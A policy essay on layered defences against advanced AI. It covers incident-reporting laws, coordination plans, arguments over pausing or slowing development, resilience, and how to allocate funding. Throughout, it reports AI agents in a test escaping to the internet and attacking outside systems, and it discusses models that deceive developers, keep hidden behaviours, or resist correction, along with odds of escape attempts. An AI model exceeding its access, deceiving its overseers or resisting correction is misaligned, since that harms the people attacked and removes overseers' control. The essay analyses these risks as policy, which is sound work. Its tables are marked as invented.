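Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that federal agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress the same month that companies do almost exactly this, because people can't read that much data. The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors. Some critics want established incident-response firms to do more of this work, instead of a few small nonprofits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, an incident-response firm, and also invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research.

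All ten practices are voluntary. They are also written mainly for laboratories, a focus criticised in a TechRadar article. By its author's count, four companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half of these reached somebody outside the companies. None of the known victims was training or testing an advanced agent at the time, so the practices were not meant for them. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but the gap is real, as Services Australia needed advice on what to do with an email from a laboratory.

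NIST plans further guidance, including a revision of its standard advice on responding to incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants at a NIST workshop that agents may fail faster than human responders can react. Under one of the October practices, software inside the laboratory responds by shutting down a misbehaving agent automatically. This cuts the time to decide almost to zero, but a decision that involves three organisations is much harder to automate.

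### Deadlines for reports

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a European Union code of practice set deadlines. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, which mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
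| RAISE Act | Safety incidents, on a similar model | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the company's model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

SB 53's deadlines did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, which sounds closer to what the agents did. But the law makes an exception for evaluations, and KQED reports that this covers tests like OpenAI's. A lawyer might dispute that, because the exception is for tests designed to bring out deception and OpenAI was testing hacking, but Bonta's suit relies on older, more general laws.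 According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of the similar incidents that summer triggered SB 53 either.

The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, is a better fit because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. Five days from 20 July would have been 25 July, and OpenAI had gone public by then.

The bigger weakness is that these deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward from 10 September to 15 August and cut the total delay from 84 days to 58. A 15-day rule would have cut it to 70. If OpenAI had found the breach in half the time, it would have saved about as much time as under the 72-hour rule, even if it had then taken just as long to report it.

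A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can reward a company for not looking for breaches, because the deadline never starts for a breach it doesn't find. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require laboratories to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to tighten security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told him that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards may still be necessary. SB 53 already applies its heaviest duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and a monitoring rule could use the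 same threshold.

The reports also go to the wrong place to help an operator quickly. Under SB 53 (text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack), they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which from January 2027 must give legislators and the governor an anonymised report once a year. That may help them improve the law, but a water company that uses the model involved in an incident needs to hear about it the same day and be told which model it was.

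### Agreeing on responses in advance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that laboratories' safety frameworks concentrate on prevention and leave out how institutions would respond together if prevention failed. As a result, institutions would have the important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

He proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory. Laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what signal would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts, and use drills and real incidents to improve the scenarios. It might find, for example, that a laboratory plans to withdraw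 a dangerous model within an hour while the hospitals that use it expect a day's notice.

For an incident like the one at Medicare, an agreed plan might look like this invented example:

| Signal | Who acts | What they do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet without permission | Laboratory | Stops it and similar agents, and checks what they reached | 1 hour |
| The agent has entered somebody else's system | Laboratory | Phones a named person at the victim and at the national cybersecurity centre, and sends logs | 24 hours |
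| The victim provides an essential service | Cybersecurity centre | Tells similar operators what to look for | 6 hours |
| Another operator finds the same signs | Operator | Isolates the system and starts its fallback | 1 hour |

Under the second rule, Australia would have heard by 13 August even if OpenAI had missed the first signal. The plan also removes most of the time needed to decide, because the institutions have made the decisions beforehand.

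Mengesha takes his models from other fields. The IAEA has a standard scale for nuclear events, so that countries don't have to agree on terms during an accident. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must tell the World Health Organization promptly about outbreaks that might become international emergencies. But an independent panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19 concluded in 2021 that the international alert system had been too slow, even though countries had agreed to it years earlier.

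Such plans are rare for good reasons. A company that publishes its triggers loses room to bargain with regulators and competitors. It also pays the full cost of a standby team, while the benefits go to everyone. Triggers that are too sensitive produce false alarms that people learn to ignore, and triggers that are not sensitive enough let harm build up unnoticed. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to public contracts or computing power, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act on their own triggers. He also thinks openness might improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments. That is plausible but untested for AI, and a company can file an impressive plan it does not intend to follow.

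A registry would take years to set up and could only cover scenarios people had thought of. Some of the failures of 2026 had simpler remedies. OpenAI's incident leaders needed to hear what another team had seen in May, and its email to Services Australia needed to reach a person on duty. Governments and laboratories could exchange phone numbers that somebody answers at night, and test them every few months, without waiting for a law or a panel of experts.

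## Whether layering is the right strategy

Even if every warning reached the right person on time, spreading effort over five layers could still be a poor use of money and political attention. The case for doing it has four premises:

1. No single layer is reliable enough.
2. The layers fail for sufficiently different reasons.
3. When one layer fails, another still has time to act.
4. A new layer does not weaken the ones already there.

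If all four premises are true, it seems to follow that governments, companies and donors should spread their effort across the layers. Each has critics, and some people who accept most of the premises still want one layer to get most of the money.

### Proof as a single safeguard

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof could make one layer sufficient, because even a superintelligent machine can't do what is mathematically impossible. AI could search for a proof that a system obeys its specification, and people could check the proof with a short, simple program even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

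But a proof covers only what is in the specification. Engineers might prove that a dam's software never opens the gates when the river below is high, but a broken sensor could still cause them to open at the wrong time. Dung and Mai argue that a formal definition of AI safety may likewise be too narrow, or that a provably safe system may perform so badly that nobody uses it.

In one experiment, three standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden behaviour from a model. The need for more than one layer therefore seems well supported, at least for systems like today's, but the experiment also suggests that several layers may not be enough.

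### Stopping development

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think that layers will fail against a system much more capable than the people overseeing it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, and that training leaves a system with aims nobody chose. Such a system would look for a way past anything that blocked those aims. Its overseers could expect it to succeed without knowing how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess engine without being able to predict its moves.

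On this view, the layers can all fail for the same reason, because filters, evaluators and power engineers all depend on people anticipating what the system will do. Researchers can also test a safety method only on systems too weak to defeat them, but it has to work the first time on a system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't reach to repair after launch. They conclude that governments must halt development worldwide.

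Some arithmetic shows why repeated attempts worry them. In the earlier example of five layers with the same hard cases, about 0.5% of dangers got past all five. A system that could make 1,000 independent attempts at those odds, without anyone noticing, would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The obvious reply is that people may notice a failed attempt and shut the system down. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that people detect a failed attempt and stop the system for good. The chance that the system succeeds before they stop it is

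s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

With s at 0.5% and d at 10%, the system's chance of success is about 5%, far below 99%. With d at 1%, it is 33%. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a more capable system to make better attempts and hide them better, or to cooperate until it was sure of winning. If s rises to 5% while d stays at 1%, the system succeeds 84% of the time.

The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether people notice failed attempts and act on them. Some evidence supports the pessimistic side. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue, and Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. But the attacking agents left plenty of traces, and Hugging Face contained them within days.

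People also disagree about what the attack revealed. David Krueger, whose campaign group Evitable wants to end the AI race, said he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped "putting my life at risk". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to talk of "rogue" AI and blamed faulty reward functions in a system carrying out its assigned task, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. If she is right, better engineering should prevent much of this behaviour, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it will mostly fix the failures of systems too weak to be the real danger.

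Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency founder who gave money to the Future of Life Institute, offered another reply in 2025 while criticising *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances rapidly and may wipe out humanity. He objected that it gives the AI extraordinary new powers but leaves the defenders with little more than they have today. By then, people with their own AI tools could also have better software, air filters and vaccines. This helps only if those tools keep acting in the defenders' interests, which Yudkowsky and Soares would not assume.

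A ban would also need layers. MIRI's draft treaty depends on chip counts and inspections, and a secret laboratory might be discovered only if an employee spoke out. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is better understood as a case for putting the layers in place before the dangerous system exists. The argument is strong for a system far beyond human ability and much weaker for today's systems. Nobody knows at what point between the two a failure would become irreversible, which is a good reason to prepare the means to stop development before anyone is sure of needing them.

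Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would answer the worry about authoritarian states and leave only the other two reasons against pausing. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or why he expects to find out in time if it isn't.

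### Slowing development

Amodei wants to keep the layers but thinks they need more time. In his September essay, he wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can now study such behaviour. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

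He changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That period has not yet ended.

Legislation is one way to slow AI development, and Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a wider pacing rule, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But legislatures also move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a day to say hello. He therefore wants companies to agree on standards while governments work on laws, according to The Indian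 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less certain that slowing down is worth it. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They accept that AI research is becoming more automated, but think it is less clear how much this will accelerate AI or how dangerous it will be. They recommend setting danger thresholds now. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models.

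Meanwhile, they recommend only measures that meet five tests. For instance, a measure must have few downsides if the danger never appears, and must not put careful laboratories or countries at a disadvantage. Giving the government better information easily meets these tests, while a long compulsory pause would probably fail.

Delay is also valuable only if people use it well. If a company stops improving its models for a year but moves nobody to safety work, the pause does little for safety. Because laboratories increasingly use AI for safety research, holding back the models may slow that research too. Slowing down works best when safety researchers already have good questions but lack the time to answer them, which is roughly how Amodei sees the present.

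OpenAI's position has moved towards his. Altman says that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", but he considers slower progress worth accepting. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI previously put more emphasis on society's ability to cope.

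### Putting resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this ability deserves most of the effort. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually because people and organisations took decades to adapt. They argue that a system needs more than intelligence to gain power. It also needs access to money, machines and networks, which people can restrict.

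Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience over nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous abilities in a few trusted hands, because nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If a country's only protection against an AI-designed attack is that no criminal has the model, one theft ends that protection. Email filters and software repairs, by contrast, work whichever model an attacker uses. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion."

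Drastic measures against superintelligence could backfire if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly jobs will change. She objects that they have chosen the wrong question, since AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

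The evidence is unlikely to settle this quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that each worldview can seem obviously true to the people who hold it. They were wary even of readers who adopted their view because one model, GPT-5, had disappointed them. By the same logic, one impressive model shouldn't convert anyone to the opposite view, but a year of agents breaking into other organisations' systems is better evidence than a single release.

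In a joint article with the *AI 2027* team in November 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that a very strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. The case for putting resilience first therefore depends partly on how soon such a system will arrive.

Buterin reaches a similar policy from a different starting point. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone control over everybody else. His examples included vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. In January 2025 he added that, in case resilience is not enough, governments could have the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two as an emergency measure.

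*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, makes a more modest case, presenting adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which become harder to enforce as more developers become able to build capable models. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against election manipulation, for example, a government might make false videos illegal, teach voters to spot them and have a way to rerun a corrupted vote.

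The time available to adapt follows from the falling cost of training. If a laboratory first reaches a dangerous ability with 10²⁶ operations, a small group might manage it once the requirement has dropped to 10²⁴. That many operations would take about 700,000 hours on a single H100 chip, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A hundredfold drop is about 6.6 halvings, so at Epoch AI's central estimate of eight months each, society has

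8 × log₂(100) ≈ 53 months

The same estimate's range of five to 14 months gives a window of 33 to 93 months. The window is much shorter if somebody steals or publishes the first model's weights.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls this kind of opportunity a "defender's window". Defenders used one in "Black October", a set of disclosures about serious flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. According to Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, frontier AI systems found the flaws, and disclosing them was part of an urgent effort to improve software security. Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, expects more of these urgent projects, some of them overlapping, as AI acquires other abilities that people can use for good or harm. A government that can handle one such project may struggle with several at once.

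Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, makes the company's wider case for resilience. Its examples are cities, which survived fire through hydrants, fire brigades and building codes, and electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but now sees alignment as only one part of what is needed.

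These precedents support layering, but they also expose the main weakness in the case for resilience. By Zaremba's own account, resilience to fire took millennia to develop and resilience to electricity took decades. People learned from many separate fires, none of which destroyed every city. Society can learn in the same way if AI's worst failures are like fires, in which case Narayanan and Kapoor's priorities make sense, but not if one failure could be final.

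### Whether later layers excuse recklessness

Sagan's worry about overcompensation also applies between layers, since a laboratory may take less care if it expects others to limit the damage. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared resilience to AI with seat belts, safer roads and traffic laws, and wrote that the purpose of those measures "wasn't to stop people from driving", according to the Los Angeles Times.

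Extra layers of defence may lead laboratories to take more risks. Economists have debated the same effect in drivers. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that seat belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers took more risks. But a laboratory has more reason than a driver to take extra risks, because it bears only a small share of the harm it causes, whereas a driver who crashes may get hurt.

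A good fallback can survive some of this. If it prevents a share v of the damage, the company can multiply the risk by

1 / (1 − v)

before the public is worse off than it was without the fallback. For a fallback that prevents 60% of the damage, the break-even point is a risk 2.5 times as high. This calculation covers only the harms that the fallback reduces, though. A company that doubled its risks because power stations had better manual controls would also double the chance that its model helped someone make a pathogen, against which those controls are useless.

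Altman's recent remarks have strengthened this worry. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier he had told the Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable. The two statements are consistent if he was willing to accept only small harms, but a company can't always tell in advance how large a harm will be.

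Austin's main objection is that nobody elected Altman to make this choice, and that the people who would live with the bad things had no say in it. She cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that his principles, which include resilience, also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions. Resilience is a convenient principle for a company that sells access to AI, though it could still be right.

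The best answer to the problem is to make laboratories pay for carelessness even when other layers limit the damage. Amodei wants new laws to leave existing liability intact, so that a company that follows safety rules can still be sued. thezvi agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so it may treat the largest harms much like smaller ones.

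### Cost and competition with China

Critics on the other side argue that layers make American companies too careful. Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* reports that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". In this view, tests, audits and pauses may each be reasonable, but together they could let a less careful rival take the lead. If Chinese developers then built the most capable systems with weaker safeguards, the extra American layers might have increased the danger.

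How much a delay matters depends on how far American laboratories are ahead of their Chinese competitors. If the lead were six months, one six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of it, and four would use up almost all of it. Amodei thinks the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks it is even larger. Altman has said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

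The complaint applies to some layers much more than others. A long review before training can delay a laboratory, but keeping paper records in a hospital doesn't, and a law that protects whistleblowers does so only if a disclosure leads to a pause. Somebody who puts competition with China first could therefore still support much of the layered defence, especially the measures that protect infrastructure.

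Amodei proposes preserving the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing the theft of models. Fist and colleagues want to extend the lead, partly to buy time and partly to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But China may see these efforts as a reason not to negotiate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The controls make it safer for the United States to slow down, but they may also make it harder to reach an international agreement to do so.

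### Where the next $100 million should go

Even if all four premises were true, they wouldn't justify funding every layer equally. A planner with $100 million to spend needs to know which layer would reduce the risk most, and that depends on the type of harm.

Following Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the planner can ask how much it would cost to halve the chance that each layer fails, given that the others have failed. These figures, in millions of dollars, are invented, but there are reasons for the differences between them.

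| Layer | Attack on a power grid | Engineered pathogen | System that resists correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Governments | 600 | 150 | 500 |
| Independent evaluators | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Infrastructure operators | 200 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Civil society | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 |

If h is the cost of a halving, spending x on a layer reduces the total risk by

1 − 2^(−x/h)

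For the grid attack, the planner should give the money to the operators. An attacker can switch to another company's model or one with published weights, so better safeguards at one laboratory stop only some attacks. Manual controls and tested backups help regardless of which model the attacker used. In its advice on collective cyber defence, OpenAI also asks security companies to give infrastructure operators hands-on help with new tools and to check that repairs work. On the table's figures, giving the operators $100 million would cut the risk by 29%, compared with 12% if the money were split evenly among the five layers.

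The choice is different for an engineered pathogen, because fallbacks do little against an infection. Where DNA companies can choose whether to screen orders, a criminal can look for one that doesn't. A government could forbid the sale of dangerous sequences to unvetted customers and pay inspectors to enforce the rule. With the invented figures, this cuts the risk by 37%, compared with 18% for an even split.

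The closest alternative is protection that works against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air and better masks, which Zaremba also recommends. It costs more in the table because so many buildings need it. But it would still work if the criminal made the DNA instead of buying it from a company, so a planner who thought that was likely might choose it.

Spending the same $100 million on infrastructure operators would cut the risk from a system that resists correction by only 3%, because a hospital that can work without AI has not regained control of the system. The laboratory matters most for this risk, but it already has large resources and a commercial reason to judge its own work favourably. METR has only six people at Anthropic, so more money for evaluators could add a lot of scrutiny. In this example, giving evaluators the $100 million cuts the risk by 29%, compared with 14% for an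 even split.

That result depends on laboratories acting on what evaluators find. If laboratories can ignore a warning, halving the evaluators' failure rate may cost $600 million instead of $200 million, and the next $100 million should go to alignment research or monitoring at the laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect no amount of money to make any layer reliable against such a system once it existed, and would spend everything on getting governments to stop it from being built.

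Diminishing returns eventually make it better to fund more than one layer. After operators have bought the obvious backups and trained their staff, halving the risk again costs them more. For the grid attack, once that cost passes $600 million, the money is better spent on governments. A planner should therefore keep moving money to wherever the next halving is cheapest, which usually means funding several layers, but rarely equally.

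A planner who fears all three harms must also compare them. Suppose a grid attack has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so a 29% cut is worth $290 million a year. A system that resisted correction might cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The same cut is then worth $29 billion a year if the annual chance is one in 1,000, but only $29 million if it is one in a million, in which case the money would be better spent on the grid.

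Narayanan and Yudkowsky disagree so widely about that last probability that they could agree on every figure in the table and still spend the money differently. A planner who can't choose between their estimates might start with measures that help against several harms, such as quickly finding out what a model has done and telling the people at risk.
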